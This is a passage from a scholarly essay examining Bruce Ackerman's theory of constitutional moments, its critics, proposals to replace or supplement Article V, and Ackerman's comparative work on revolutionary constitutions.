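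So Ackerman needs no new condition, but his existing one also counts against the Founding because of the people the Founding shut out. A dualist could try a narrower rule, requiring a movement to respect at least the electorate that the last constitutional moment established. The Redeemers broke that rule and the Founders arguably did not, but Congress also broke it in 1867 by excluding many former Confederates.

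### How many moments were there?

Kramer reports that McConnell found as many as eleven periods that might satisfy the criteria. Kramer himself mentions other possibilities, including the election of 1832, which centered on the future of the national bank, and that of 1976, the first presidential election after Watergate.

The number of moments matters because a new constitutional principle rarely cancels the old ones outright, so judges have to reconcile them. Ackerman calls this work synthesis. Suzanna Sherry (1992), in *The Ghost of Liberalism Past*, admires his account of it, though she is scathing about most of *Foundations*. After Reconstruction, judges had one pair to reconcile, the principles of the Founding and those of the 1860s. After the New Deal they had three pairs. With *n* moments there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eleven moments would give judges fifty-five. Kramer says that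 if the rival candidates qualify, synthesis becomes impossibly difficult and each moment's principles matter less.

In *Constitutional Moments and Punctuated Equilibria*, the political scientist Walter Dean Burnham counts six upheavals in American politics, which he argues stays fairly stable for a long generation and then changes abruptly. Three of the six are Ackerman's. The others also changed the constitutional order, but Burnham agrees that Ackerman's three were by far the largest. His agreement gives Ackerman only limited support. If the size of the outcome distinguishes the three, then the stages do not, because a modest change might pass through all of them and an enormous one might skip them.

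Burnham also places an upheaval in the 1890s, when politics, legal doctrine and the role of the Supreme Court all shifted, and he disputes that a constitutional moment must be progressive. Ackerman's account of that decade is mainly about the Populists, who lost, while Burnham pays more attention to the order the winners built. He argues that the conservative Court before 1937 rested on political foundations as strong as the New Deal's, and that most large questions came out the way most of the public wanted. If he is right, Ackerman may have missed a popular decision because it favored the side defending property.

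Mark Tushnet, as Kramer summarises him, defends the short list on the ground that politicians constantly claim to speak for the people, and a test that admits only the clearest cases gives them less room to do so falsely. Such strictness makes sense if accepting a false mandate does more harm than missing a real one. But the test has to be equally strict in every case, including those whose results the judge likes.

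### Recognising a moment

Sherry doubts that anyone could apply the test evenly. She complains that Ackerman describes what has to happen at each stage but not how we would know that it had happened. The Founding and Reconstruction both ended in written texts, so they are little help in recognising a moment that leaves no text. In 1991 that left only the New Deal, and with a single example it is hard to tell which features are essential and which were accidents of Roosevelt's presidency.

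One criterion in *Foundations* is exact enough to show the difficulty. At the signaling stage, a movement's programme is supposed to be able to defeat every plausible alternative in a series of pairwise comparisons. An American election makes roughly one such comparison, between the two main candidates. And there may be no winner to find. Suppose that voters divide equally into three groups, which rank the status quo, a modest reform and a radical reform as follows:

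| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Status quo | Modest reform | Radical reform |
| Group B | Modest reform | Radical reform | Status quo |
| Group C | Radical reform | Status quo | Modest reform |

The status quo beats the modest reform by two groups to one, the modest reform beats the radical one by the same margin, and the radical reform beats the status quo. Every option loses to another, however carefully the voters have thought. Sherry notes that even a national referendum would not guarantee a considered judgment or an option that beats each of the others head to head.

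Sherry also doubts Ackerman's claims about deliberation. He predicted that a few years of argument would turn apathy into concern and ignorance into information, and she remarked in a footnote that he seemed to be "exploring alternative universes". The Gallup polls on labour law give her some support.

Sherry's best example is Reagan. She says one major difference Ackerman offers between Reagan and Roosevelt in *Foundations* is that the Senate let Roosevelt transform the Supreme Court but stopped Reagan by rejecting Bork. But Reagan then appointed Anthony Kennedy, whom Sherry considered as conservative as Bork, and his successor, George Bush, appointed David Souter and Clarence Thomas. Bork had also publicly accepted the New Deal's enlargement of federal power, so his defeat can hardly have saved it. Sherry concludes that the theory is "winner's history", in which nobody can tell a true moment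 from a false claim until the outcome is known. Later in 1992, Kennedy and Souter illustrated her point in a way she might not have expected, by helping to preserve the core of *Roe v. Wade*, which the Reagan movement had hoped to overturn.

Ackerman's later explanation, that Reagan's party never controlled all three branches, is firmer and anyone can check it, but it would not have settled the next case at the time. According to The American Prospect (2001), the Republicans who won Congress in 1994 claimed a mandate "direct from the people" to dismantle much of the strong federal government created in the 1930s. The following year, in *United States v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court limited Congress's power over commerce, and Tushnet asked whether a new constitutional moment had begun. Kramer thought it was too early to say, because whether a decision proves revolutionary or minor depends on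 how the Court uses it afterwards.

The same dispute continues over Donald Trump. emptywheel reports that his defenders have used Ackerman's idea to describe the period since the 2024 election, and rejects the description. The stages are of some use here because they show that the claim was premature, whatever its merits. When the post appeared in January 2026, Trump's opponents had not yet had a national election in which to answer his programme. The stages are probably more reliable for dismissing early claims than for confirming late ones.

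Michael Gerhardt's 1999 review essay on the second volume of *We the People* also criticizes Ackerman's common-law method as ad hoc. Ackerman tells readers to judge leaders by their public statements, not their private motives. But when the Republicans of the 1860s, and later Roosevelt and the Supreme Court, said publicly that they were following the Constitution, he argues that their statements should not be taken at face value. He therefore applies his own rule selectively, and few judges would be persuaded by a lawyer who used precedent that way.

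John McGinnis (2014), one of the critics who prefer Article V, argues in *Enduring Text vs Embedded Moments* that an amendment leaves a text judges can apply to new circumstances, whereas a constitutional moment has neither the same "indicia of quality" nor definite criteria for later use. He also thinks people know they are engaged in higher lawmaking when Article V is used, because they learned about it in school. Ackerman replied on the blog Balkinization (2014) that few Americans know even the basic rules of their government, and that ordinary voters confront a constitutional choice only after sustained mobilisation and a dramatic clash between institutions. He offered the Twenty-fourth Amendment, which banned poll taxes in federal elections, as a case in which the formal process did not make voters confront such a choice.

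McGinnis and Ackerman both have a point, because they are asking different questions. A text is plainly better for establishing what the law now is, which is what McGinnis wants to know. Ackerman is asking whether the public was involved, and the number of ratifying states is poor evidence of that.

### The theory after 2014

A rule for sorting cases should produce the same result when its author applies it twice to the same case, but Ackerman changed his answer about the civil rights era. In *Foundations* he treated *Brown* as an application of New Deal principles. He rejected the idea that the Court could act as a prophet leading the other branches, calling it "flatly inconsistent with the principles of dualist democracy". By 2006 he was devoting a Holmes Lecture to the civil rights revolution, and in his third volume, *The Civil Rights Revolution* (2014), he treated *Brown* as the signal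 that opened a new period of higher lawmaking.

Jack Balkin catalogues this change and several others in Balkinization's *Bruce 3.0* (2014), noting that Ackerman does not draw attention to them.

| | First two volumes | Third volume |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | President or Congress | Any branch, including the Court |
| Time allowed | About a decade | Twenty years, from 1954 to 1974 |
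| Size of the change | A new constitutional regime | Also a smaller "constitutional solution" within a regime |
| Main legal product | A constitution, amendments or landmark opinions | Landmark statutes that the Court upholds |
| Illegality | A typical feature | Apparently unnecessary |

Ackerman explained the purpose of the time limit in a 1999 article, arguing that if a period of higher lawmaking goes on too long, people are no longer deliberating together and the change starts to look like the slow drift of normal politics. Some of the voters who finished the argument over *Brown* had been in primary school when it began, and Balkin observes that the public of 1974 was in many respects different from the one that first argued about the case.

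Balkin, an admirer of Ackerman, offers a generous explanation. He suggests that Ackerman wants to get the facts right, so he revises his theory as he studies more history. The common law is also supposed to develop this way, with judges restating a rule when they meet a case it handles badly. On that view, the civil rights era was too important to leave out, and a theory that could not accommodate it should be revised.

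The defence is fair up to a point, but anyone who widens a rule to include one deserving case has to consider what else it now includes. The retreat from Reconstruction took about twenty years, from the elections of 1874 to the repeal of the voting laws in 1894, which was too long under the old time limit but fits the new one. The new theory also has a place for changes that judges signal, which the old one did not, so a dualist could treat the Court's voting-rights decisions of the 1870s as a signal. The revision therefore removes some of the reasons for excluding Jim Crow, and the exclusion now depends almost entirely on the requirement of fair opposition.

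Balkin's more serious worry is about what the public understood. Under Article V, everybody knows that an amendment is on the agenda. For changes made outside Article V, Ackerman has never said clearly who must know that the Constitution is changing, or how well they must understand it. Citizens cannot have been consciously following the five phases, because nobody had heard of them until Ackerman proposed them. If it is enough that people thought something fundamental was at stake, the fight over Barack Obama's health-care law would seem to qualify. Ackerman could object that the health-care fight did not go through the five phases. Balkin thinks this objection is circular, because Ackerman derived the phases from events he had already classified as constitutional changes.

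Balkin finds no public statement by an official during the civil rights era that the country was amending the Constitution outside Article V. Before leaving the Court, Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote an early draft of its 1966 opinion against state poll taxes. Ackerman draws on this draft, but Balkin points out that the Court never published it. Because the draft was secret, it cannot show what the public knew, though it may show what the justices were thinking.

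Treating statutes as amendments also has odd legal consequences. Congress sometimes changes the Voting Rights Act, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Supreme Court held part of it unconstitutional. If the Act has the standing of an amendment, neither should be possible without another round of higher lawmaking. Balkin says almost nobody except Ackerman thinks *Shelby County* was wrong for that reason. This weakens Ackerman's claim that the change was consolidated, because American lawyers accepted the civil rights laws as very important statutes, not as amendments.

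### Change without moments

Balkin would call most of these developments constructions, or new ways of carrying out the existing Constitution. Later judges may overrule a judicial construction and a later Congress may repeal a statutory one, but neither can undo an amendment. Other critics also see a steady accumulation of changes where Ackerman sees a few great decisions. In Kramer's account, each field has its own small revolution at its own time. The Supreme Court transforms criminal procedure, moves on to equality while lawyers are still absorbing the earlier change, and then turns to the separation of powers. Sherry, like The New Republic's reviewer, prefers a continuum, and would have judges consider how much popular support each change had. Gerhardt also finds change in many formal and informal practices, and credits most of it to political elites.

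Michael Dorf (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibria and Forgotten Presidents*, says that Ackerman's theory has "no normative room for profound but gradual change". The modern presidency is a good example. To justify the modern President's powers, Ackerman would have to find a moment when the people granted them, perhaps under Andrew Jackson, Lincoln or Roosevelt. But Dorf cites Gerhardt's evidence that presidential leadership grew gradually. This is a particular problem for Ackerman because his movements now usually act through the presidency, so if Gerhardt is right, the people's main channel for higher lawmaking is partly something they never decided to create.

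Kramer had criticised Ackerman along these lines but came to think the criticism unfair. Ackerman knows that the constitution changes all the time. He claims only that most of this change lacks the authority of a mobilised people, and a history of gradual change does not refute that. It may even support him, since busy citizens can easily miss change that comes in small steps. The gradualists probably describe American constitutional law more accurately, but a judge who knows how doctrine changed still does not know which parts of it an ordinary majority should be free to undo.

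Kramer has a different objection, which applies even when a moment is genuine. Ackerman's moments establish broad principles that judges then extend across constitutional law. Reconstruction stood for freedom and equality, which could lead to freedom of contract and so to *Lochner*. The New Deal stood for active government, and Ackerman traces to it both *Brown* and *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), which protected married couples' use of contraception on privacy grounds. Kramer complained that nobody asked the public to adopt such principles during the New Deal. We might therefore correctly identify a moment when the people made a decision but badly misread what they decided.

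### The people's decision and the right decision

If the retreat from Reconstruction had satisfied every one of Ackerman's conditions, it would have been no less unjust. Black Southerners could have voted freely and their allies could have campaigned for ten years, and a national majority could have heard them out and still chosen segregation. McConnell's example is disturbing partly because it makes it easy to confuse whether the people made a decision with whether that decision was right. The first depends on how they made it, and the second on what it does to those who have to live under it.

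Ackerman separates the question of whether a constitutional change is valid from whether it is just, and accepts that an unjust amendment can be valid. Levinson recalls an example from *Foundations* in which the states ratify an amendment that makes Christianity the state religion and forbids the public worship of other gods. Ackerman writes that as a judge he would have a duty to uphold it. Levinson thinks a judge who cannot in good conscience uphold such an amendment should presumably resign rather than pretend that the Constitution means something else.

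Sherry takes the example as proof that Ackerman ranks consent above morality. Kramer criticizes Ackerman's reasoning. In 1994 Ackerman conceded that the people's unlimited power to make law is hard to justify on pure principle, but he maintained that the American Constitution presupposes it, since the Constitution has coexisted with grave injustice from the start. Kramer calls this "a clumsy sort of pragmatism", because a country's failure to live up to its ideals does not make every later injustice legitimate. He also cites Miriam and William Galston, who point out that the Declaration of Independence makes the protection of rights the purpose of government. Kramer is persuasive, but his argument concerns whether citizens owe such a law their obedience and gives no reason to deny that the people chose it.

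One problem with putting rights first is that somebody has to decide which rights. Ackerman makes this point in *De-Schooling Constitutional Law* against Randy Barnett, who locates sovereignty in each individual. Ackerman says that anyone who bases a constitution on John Locke's natural rights must be ready to defend Locke against John Rawls, the twentieth-century philosopher of the social contract. Locke and Rawls would give very different answers about property, for instance, and many citizens would reject a judge's choice of either one.

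Some rights bear on both whether a constitutional change is genuine and whether it is just. If a movement jails its critics or closes their newspapers, it wrongs them and also destroys the evidence that the public heard the other side. Kramer mentions, among the objections to Ackerman's premise, the argument that it makes little sense to call a result democratic without certain rights. An established church is a harder case because it would be unjust to religious minorities but might still leave them able to vote and to campaign for repeal.

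A considered decision may also be somewhat more likely to be a good one. Levinson asks why anyone should respect popular judgments if they are no more likely to be sound than a coin toss. A process that makes people answer objections for ten years should make sound judgments more likely, at least when those who stand to lose can speak. But it still leaves plenty of room for error. Americans banned alcohol by formal amendment after decades of agitation, then repealed the ban fourteen years after ratifying it.

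A mobilised people can make a terrible mistake, so it might want to protect some rights from its own future majorities. Levinson notes that Ackerman is open to this. In *Foundations*, Ackerman considers an entrenched Bill of Rights, which later majorities could not amend, provided it first won "deep and decisive popular support". The protection would then be the people's own decision, and judges would enforce it for the same reason they enforce the people's other decisions.

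It is unclear what such a guarantee could do against a later movement that meets the same burdens. On Sherry's reading, Ackerman would enforce an amendment that made Christianity the national religion forever, even if a later period of higher lawmaking had rejected it. She argues that if one generation can dictate how later ones may change the law, then the framers did so when they wrote Article V, and the New Deal was invalid. Ackerman could answer that a later people may override an entrenched clause, much as the Founders overrode the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation. The clause would then bind only officials and ordinary majorities, but it would still be worth having, because a movement against free speech would have to break the law openly, giving its opponents plenty of warning.

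## Who certifies that the people have spoken, and can the test be written in advance?

Even if a later people may override an entrenched right, officials need to know whether it has done so. Some person or body, the certifier, must have the authority to declare that the people have decided. Under Article V, the certifier mostly counts states. Ackerman's stages produce nothing so easy to count, and he never names a single certifier. In his histories, several groups certify the change, mostly after the event.

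### Certification after the event

The Supreme Court helps certify that the people have spoken when it stops resisting the change. After the Court's switch in 1937, lawyers could no longer rely on the old limits on federal power, but one retreat is weak evidence because the same justices might have changed their minds again. Ackerman therefore looks for later opinions that treat the change as settled. Landry notes that *Foundations* dates the end of this process to Roosevelt's third term, more than four years after the 1936 election.

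Senators and lawyers later help certify what the people have decided. In the Holmes Lectures, Ackerman describes the confirmation hearings of John Roberts and Samuel Alito, at which senators asked whether certain decisions were "superprecedents", too well established to overrule. He says no nominee who refused to embrace *Brown* could win confirmation, but a nominee could safely admit to being puzzled by the written Constitution's guarantee of "a republican form of government". Lawyers evidently treat some decisions as more fundamental than parts of the text.

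But the same hearings show how unreliable this kind of recognition is. Senator Arlen Specter asked Roberts whether *Roe v. Wade* was a "super-duper precedent", since the Court had passed up 38 chances to overrule it. The Court overruled it in 2022. Ackerman also cites the Missouri Compromise, an 1820 law that restricted the spread of slavery. In 1849 Senator Stephen Douglas said Americans had "canonized" it in their hearts. Five years later he backed the bill that repealed it, and Abraham Lincoln quoted his words against him. Ackerman uses the episode to show that Americans have long given some statutes constitutional standing. It is at least as good evidence that a statute accepted for a generation can lose that standing in a single session of Congress.

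Ackerman proposes to identify superprecedents by asking whether they were turning points in the process through which the people exercise their sovereignty. This is a better test than lawyers' reverence for a precedent, but applying it requires a historian, and historians need time. Ackerman dates the end of the civil rights revolution to the early 1970s, yet in 2006 he was still complaining that the legal profession had not begun to consider whether the revolution's landmark statutes belonged at the centre of constitutional law.

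In *We the People: Each and Every One* (2014), an essay on Ackerman's third volume, Georgetown law professor Randy Barnett asks how self-consciously the people can have changed the Constitution if specialists in constitutional law did not know about the change fifty years later. In practice, he says, Ackerman has to tell everyone what the people decided.

Ackerman could answer that voters in 1964 knew what they thought of segregated restaurants, whatever lawyers later called the result. That is true, but he also claims that those voters put the matter beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. It is hard to see how they could have agreed to that without knowing it was at stake.

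Hindsight creates a deeper problem for dualism. Ackerman compares judges to passengers in the last carriage of a train crossing a mountain range, who see the nearest peaks in detail and the distant ones as broad shapes. Landry replies that judges so far from the New Deal take its legitimacy for granted because they were trained to. If later acceptance can cure an illegal change, a usurper only has to stay in power long enough. The people then act "as rejecters rather than ratifiers", and a change can become fundamental because they did not oppose it. This conflicts with Ackerman's premise that an inattentive public decides very little, since certification by long acquiescence counts inattention as consent.

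### The case for a rule written beforehand

Law & Liberty's 2014 post *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* repeats McGinnis's complaint that nobody tells voters in a constitutional moment that they are changing the Constitution. Barnett adds that supporters of the New Deal and the civil rights laws told the public these measures fitted the existing Constitution. It seems unfair to reinterpret the public's acceptance of that assurance as a vote to amend it.

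A proposal's backers can give notice without using Article V. Landry says they should identify the proposal as a constitutional amendment even if they also announce that they will use another route. He imagines a petition during the New Deal in which a majority of citizens granted the federal government full power to regulate the economy. It would have broken the amendment rules, but nobody who signed it could have doubted its purpose.

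Barnett gives the fullest defence of a written procedure. Under Article V, everyone knows the required majority in advance, the public knows that a change to the fundamental law is on offer, and an agreed text fixes its terms. He supports this with Lon Fuller's 1941 article on why contract law gives special weight to promises made in a particular form, such as a sealed document. In Fuller's account, a form does three jobs:

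- It provides evidence that the transaction took place.
- It makes people pause before they commit themselves.
- It gives them a recognised way to make a binding promise, so that a court need not guess whether they meant to.

Later writers on contracts added that putting terms on paper forces the parties to settle details they might otherwise leave vague.

Fuller's argument works rather well against Ackerman's comparison of higher lawmaking to marriage. Marriage is a credible commitment partly because the couple know when they are making it. Citizens who learn only later, from a historian, that they made a constitutional commitment in 1964 could reasonably ask for evidence that they did.

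Without a fixed form, the certifier also has more room to favour one side. Barnett's example is the public campaign against busing, which Ackerman himself documents. Gallup found 76 percent of Americans against busing and 18 percent in favour, and the issue helped Nixon win in a landslide in 1972. Ackerman treats these years as the end of the mobilisation for civil rights. Barnett says Ackerman never considers whether voters were imposing a new constitutional limit on the government, and concludes that constitutional moments are a ratchet that can only remove limits on power.

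The charge goes too far, because one landslide would not complete Ackerman's stages. Opponents of busing would still have had to carry a definite measure through further elections. But they could fairly complain that nobody had told them what they had to do to win.

A written text also helps later judges. The Voting Rights Act required some states and localities to obtain federal approval before changing their election rules, and a formula from the 1960s determined which places were covered. Congress kept the formula when it renewed the Act in 2006, although, according to Law & Liberty, one appeals judge observed that Black turnout was by then higher in the covered areas than elsewhere. If the people had made the Act fundamental law, the judges in *Shelby County* would have needed to know whether that law included the formula or only the principle behind it. An amendment might also have left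 this unclear, but it would have given the judges an agreed text to interpret.

### What Article V counts

Under Article V, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. That is thirty-eight of the fifty states, so thirteen can block an amendment. Levinson calculates that ratification by legislatures requires the approval of at least 75 chambers, since every state legislature except Nebraska's has two.

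Article V's threshold is public and exact, but it measures agreement among states, and Ackerman objects that Americans now think of themselves as one nation. In the Holmes Lectures he says that it gives a veto to the thirteen smallest states, which hold five percent of the population. That is the worst case, since Vermont and Wyoming are unlikely to block the same amendment, but a rule that allows such a veto can't be a very good measure of national opinion.

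Landry defends the states' role as a deliberate choice. In *Federalist 39*, Madison described the amendment process as partly national and partly federal, and the states' equal votes in the Senate rest on the same compromise. Replacing the states with a national electorate would therefore be a large constitutional change. Landry is right about that, and his argument explains why states should have a say, but it does not show that their votes are better evidence of what the American people have concluded.

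Article V can also certify a decision that hardly anyone considered. Ackerman calls the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which stops members of Congress from giving themselves an immediate pay rise, an "odd little provision". Congress proposed it in 1789, almost everyone forgot it for nearly two centuries, and the states completed its ratification in 1992. The rule is probably sensible, but it was not ratified through mobilised deliberation.

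Even an exact rule needs someone to certify that it has been met. Landry recalls that in the 1980s some taxpayers challenged the amendment that permits a federal income tax. They argued that the states had ratified slightly different wordings, and one claimed that Ohio had not been a state when it ratified. The courts rejected these arguments, but they still had to hear them. A written rule helps by making such disputes narrow and usually easy to settle.

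Barnett accepts that Article V may be too demanding and would relax it by changing its text. Others have drafted such changes. The National Constitution Center's *The Proposed Amendments* would reduce the share of Congress needed to propose an amendment from two-thirds to three-fifths. Feingold and Prindiville, in *Using the Tools We Have*, would have voters ratify amendments by referendum and would require, among other conditions, majorities in a sufficient number of states. Any such reform would have to pass under the present Article V, so the states that benefit from the veto could use it to block the reform.

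### Amar's majority and Ackerman's two votes

Akhil Amar would let a majority of the whole nation amend the Constitution outside Article V. In Landry's account, Amar starts from how the Constitution's supporters answered opponents who called it illegal: they said the people were sovereign. Amar argues that if the people were sovereign then, they still are, and a national referendum is a plausible way for them to act. His tentative view in 1988 was that the majority must be deliberative rather than merely passing, and that this might require conventions both to propose an amendment and to ratify it.

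His rule is simple, and it removes the small states' veto. But the word "deliberative" brings back much of the difficulty of certifying that the people have spoken. A convention can show that its delegates deliberated, but that is weaker evidence that the voters who chose them did. The rule also doesn't require support to last, so the majority might be gone a year later.

Ackerman has proposed a written procedure to operate alongside Article V. According to Landry, the version in *Foundations* requires a proposal by the President, consent by two-thirds of Congress, and approval by three-fifths of the voters at two consecutive presidential elections. According to Levinson, the later version in *Transformations* lets only a second-term President make the proposal. After Congress approves the proposal, it goes to the voters at the next two presidential elections and becomes part of the Constitution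 if it gains "popular approval".

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who must consent | Who ratifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article V, usual route | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress | Nobody else | Three-quarters of the states |
| Amar | Possibly a convention | Nobody else | A deliberative national majority, possibly through a convention |
| Ackerman, 1991 | The President | Two-thirds of Congress | Three-fifths of voters, twice |
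| Ackerman, 1998 | A second-term President | Congress, by an unclear majority | Voters, twice, by an unstated majority |

Levinson thinks the 1998 version probably keeps the two-thirds requirement in Congress, but he admits that Ackerman's wording could mean a simple majority. The passage he quotes also gives no figure for the popular vote. It is odd to leave these thresholds open in a procedure whose main advantage over the historical stages is that everyone can know the rules.

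Landry suspected that Ackerman had chosen three-fifths so that the New Deal would pass in retrospect. If so, three-fifths was too high, since Roosevelt won about 61 percent of the vote in 1936 but only about 55 percent in 1940, though those votes were for a candidate rather than a measure.

Ackerman's other cases fit the written test no better. Andrew Johnson would never have proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, so the Republicans of 1866 would have had to fall back on Article V. Lyndon Johnson won only one presidential election and might not have counted as a second-term President in 1965. Every change since the Founding that Ackerman credits to the people could therefore have failed the test.

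This mismatch arises because the written procedure substitutes a President's re-election for the signaling stage and its years of argument and recruitment. Anyone can verify a re-election, but it is weak evidence that a movement exists. Eisenhower, for example, won a second term by leaving the constitutional settlement alone.

The written version avoids the bundling problem because voters judge a text. The Constitution now limits Presidents to two terms, so the President who made the proposal cannot be a candidate at either vote. Personal popularity like Roosevelt's, which makes the New Deal elections so hard to interpret, would matter much less.

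The procedure also tests whether support lasts. A President who made the proposal early in a second term would wait almost eight years for the final result, and one who made it just before the next election would wait a little over four. Levinson expects five or six years to be typical and objects that the procedure would be useless for an urgent problem. The delay is a real drawback, but it is unavoidable in any test designed to distinguish a settled judgment from a reaction to an emergency.

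The larger loss is in deliberation. *Foundations*, the first volume of *We the People*, requires a movement to win unusual attention from citizens and give its opponents a fair chance to organise. The referendum rule checks neither condition. A measure could win twice even if the campaigns drew little attention and one side did nearly all the talking. The rule also does not require a court to resist the measure or former opponents to accept the result.

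Ackerman relies on Congress to prevent some of this. Levinson quotes his view that representatives are often better than voters at spotting "the selfish motives that lurk behind attractive slogans". Levinson replies that Ackerman judges direct democracy too much by California, when he could also look at Oregon, Maine, Switzerland or New Zealand.

Levinson's main objection is that the President and Congress would never let the most important questions reach the ballot. He doubts that any President would propose letting Congress remove Presidents by a vote of no confidence. Congress is unlikely to approve proportional representation for the House, since its members won their seats under the present system. Albert (2020) identifies a "gatekeeper problem" in Article V, and Ackerman's alternative has one too. A gatekeeper does the most harm when the people want to take away its power, for example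 if a superintelligence had to certify its own dismissal.

### Rules that founders may break

Better drafting could fix the missing percentages and perhaps the gatekeepers, but not a difficulty that comes from Ackerman's account of the Founding. The delegates of 1787 broke the only existing amendment rule, and Ackerman believes that the people spoke through the resulting Constitution. If he is right, the people can decide without meeting the prescribed test, and this must hold for any test written today, including his own.

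The German jurist Carl Schmitt took this idea to its limit, writing that the people's will can express itself "independently of every prescribed procedure". Levinson sees some of Schmitt's thinking in Ackerman, who dislikes the comparison. Schmitt was hostile to liberalism and Ackerman is a liberal, but they agree that the sovereign people can act outside the legal forms. Ackerman tries to make that power safer by requiring a movement to pass through his stages.

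In the 1840s, Rhode Islanders disagreed about whether the people had adopted a new constitution. The state still had a royal charter from 1663 that kept most people from voting. Thomas Dorr and his allies organised their own assembly, drafted a "People's Constitution" and, according to Levinson, won the support of an overwhelming number of the state's voters. The charter government refused to recognise the result, declared martial law and kept control. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court declined to decide which government was lawful.

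Dorr had quite a good case by Madison's argument that forms should give way to substance, though he had none under the existing rules. He had at least held a vote, but he had organised it himself, under rules his opponents did not accept. Because the two sides recognised no common certifier, the government with more soldiers won.

Richard Tuck's book *The Sleeping Sovereign* takes its title from Thomas Hobbes's remark that a king's ministers do not become sovereign while he sleeps. They only carry out the orders he has already given. A democratic people can likewise remain sovereign after making its fundamental law and leaving the government to administer it. In their review of the book, *The Original Theory of Constitutionalism*, Grewal and Purdy argue that Article V has become so difficult to use that the American people can barely act as sovereign.

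Suppose a king tells his ministers before going to bed that they should obey only orders bearing his seal. If he wakes to find the seal missing, his ministers will follow that instruction and refuse his real orders. If he leaves no instructions about a seal, any courtier can come out of the bedroom and claim to have the king's orders. The ministers cannot avoid both dangers. A stricter rule about the seal makes them less likely to obey a false order but more likely to refuse a real one.

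Barnett tries to limit the problem by distinguishing between replacing a constitution and amending it. The Founders replaced the Articles of Confederation and made this plain by sending a new constitution to special conventions. Politicians who say they are working within the existing constitution, he argues, cannot also claim the Founders' freedom to ignore its rules. This would stop a government from carrying out a revolution while denying that anything unusual had happened, but it would not help anyone judge an open revolution.

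Landry observes that the Founders broke the old rule but put a new one in their text, so everyone knew before the conventions met that nine ratifications would be enough. Setting a new test in advance is probably the best compromise available, because a movement that announces a test it could fail has a much stronger claim to speak for the people than one that announces afterwards that it has passed.

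But the movement also chooses how hard its test will be and who may take part. The Reconstruction Congress kept Article V's three-quarters rule, then decided which Southern governments could exist to satisfy it. A people writing a test today could treat a pass as final but not a failure. That would allow for a genuine decision that the test had missed. It would also encourage losing movements to claim that they were the exception, and the certifier would have no rule for judging those claims.

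## Does the test hold up in other countries, and can a leader stage it?

Ackerman derived his stages from the history of one country with an unusually old constitution. Tushnet (2004), in *Potentially Misleading Metaphors in Comparative Constitutionalism*, reminds comparative lawyers of that origin, and his title suggests that the phrase "constitutional moment" may not suit other countries.

Ackerman himself has made conflicting statements about how the American constitutional experience relates to that of other countries. The constitutional scholar Sujit Choudhry compares them in *Ackerman's Higher Lawmaking in Comparative Constitutional Perspective* (2008). In *Foundations*, Ackerman told Americans who wanted to understand their constitution that "we must look inward, not outward". Six years later he scolded them for their "emphatic provincialism" and urged them to treat the American experience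 "as a special case, not as the paradigmatic case".

### Three paths to a constitution

In *Revolutionary Constitutions* (2019), the first volume of a planned trilogy, Ackerman argues that there are three ways countries acquire constitutions that people respect. Only one looks much like higher lawmaking. He had already sketched all three in *Three Paths to Constitutionalism* (2015).

On the revolutionary path, outsiders build a mass movement against the existing regime, defeat it, and write their principles into a constitution. Ackerman's examples include India, South Africa, Italy, France and Poland. On the insider path, an established elite makes concessions that split a popular movement, and invites the moderates to help it govern. Britain did this with the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote, and the Parliament Act of 1911, which curbed the House of Lords. On the elite path,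 an old regime collapses while most people take no part, and political leaders write a new constitution. Ackerman puts Spain, Germany and Japan on this path.

The revolutionary path resembles higher lawmaking because the movement earns its authority through years of visible sacrifice. The insider path is nearly the opposite, since the establishment succeeds by stopping the movement before it can speak for the people. The elite path can include a popular vote and still not count as higher lawmaking. Spaniards overwhelmingly approved their constitution in a 1978 referendum, but Ackerman warns against confusing such votes with mass mobilisation.

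Germany is the most awkward case for using Ackerman's stages as a test. In 1949 the Western Allies wanted West Germany's leaders to submit the new Basic Law to a referendum. The leaders refused, partly because they might have lost in Bavaria. A survey in May 1949 found that two-thirds of West Germans were not sure what the Basic Law was. Germans nevertheless came to accept it, and it has lasted far longer than many constitutions that began with public enthusiasm. People can therefore come to treat a constitution as their own without ever having decided on it, so the acceptance that marks Ackerman's consolidation phase is weak evidence of an earlier popular judgment.

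Ackerman can accept this because his comparative work has a different aim. He says he is studying how elites and the public come to believe that a constitution has authority, not judging its merits. That belief may rest on a considered decision, but it may also rest on prosperity, habit or a good founding story.

### What charisma adds

Baraggia and Violini (2020), in *Revolutionary Constitutions*, the introduction to a collection of essays on the book, set out the four periods into which Ackerman divides the revolutionary path:

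1. A movement mobilises against the old regime.
2. The victors found a new constitutional order.
3. The founders die or leave, and their successors cannot claim the same authority. Ackerman calls the result a "legitimacy vacuum".
4. Some institution, often a court, fills the vacuum and consolidates the constitution.

These periods last two generations or more, much longer than the decade Ackerman first allowed for an American constitutional moment. Individual leaders also matter more in them. Ackerman distinguishes the charisma of an organisation, whose members believe it can transform the state, from the charisma of a leader whose personal sacrifices set an example. Jawaharlal Nehru and Nelson Mandela, for example, both spent years in prison before they governed. Such leaders can persuade their followers to accept a constitution that limits what both leaders and followers may do next. Ackerman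 calls this the constitutionalisation of charisma.

The danger is dictatorship, since Lenin and Mao, he points out, also came to power through revolutionary struggle, and the constitutions their parties wrote restrained nobody. He separates the two kinds of revolution by their aims. A "totalizing" revolution tries to remake all of social life, while a revolution "on a human scale" changes only part of it. This distinction is sensible, but citizens may find it hard to apply during the struggle, because a leader's years in prison can show that he is serious without showing whether he will accept limits once he has won.

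The College of Europe's library record for *Revolutionary Constitutions* describes the book's leaders as people who used their charisma to strengthen democratic institutions rather than to keep power. That fits Mandela, who left office after one term. It fits Charles de Gaulle less well. The Alexander Hamilton Society's review, *From Revolution to the Rule of Law*, describes his constitution as more an instrument for wielding power than a cohesive system, and contrasts him with Mandela and Washington. De Gaulle may have bent the rules of his own constitution in 1962, when he used a referendum to introduce direct election of the president and so avoided the amendment procedure that required parliament's consent. But when voters rejected another reform he put to them in 1969, he accepted the defeat and resigned the next day.

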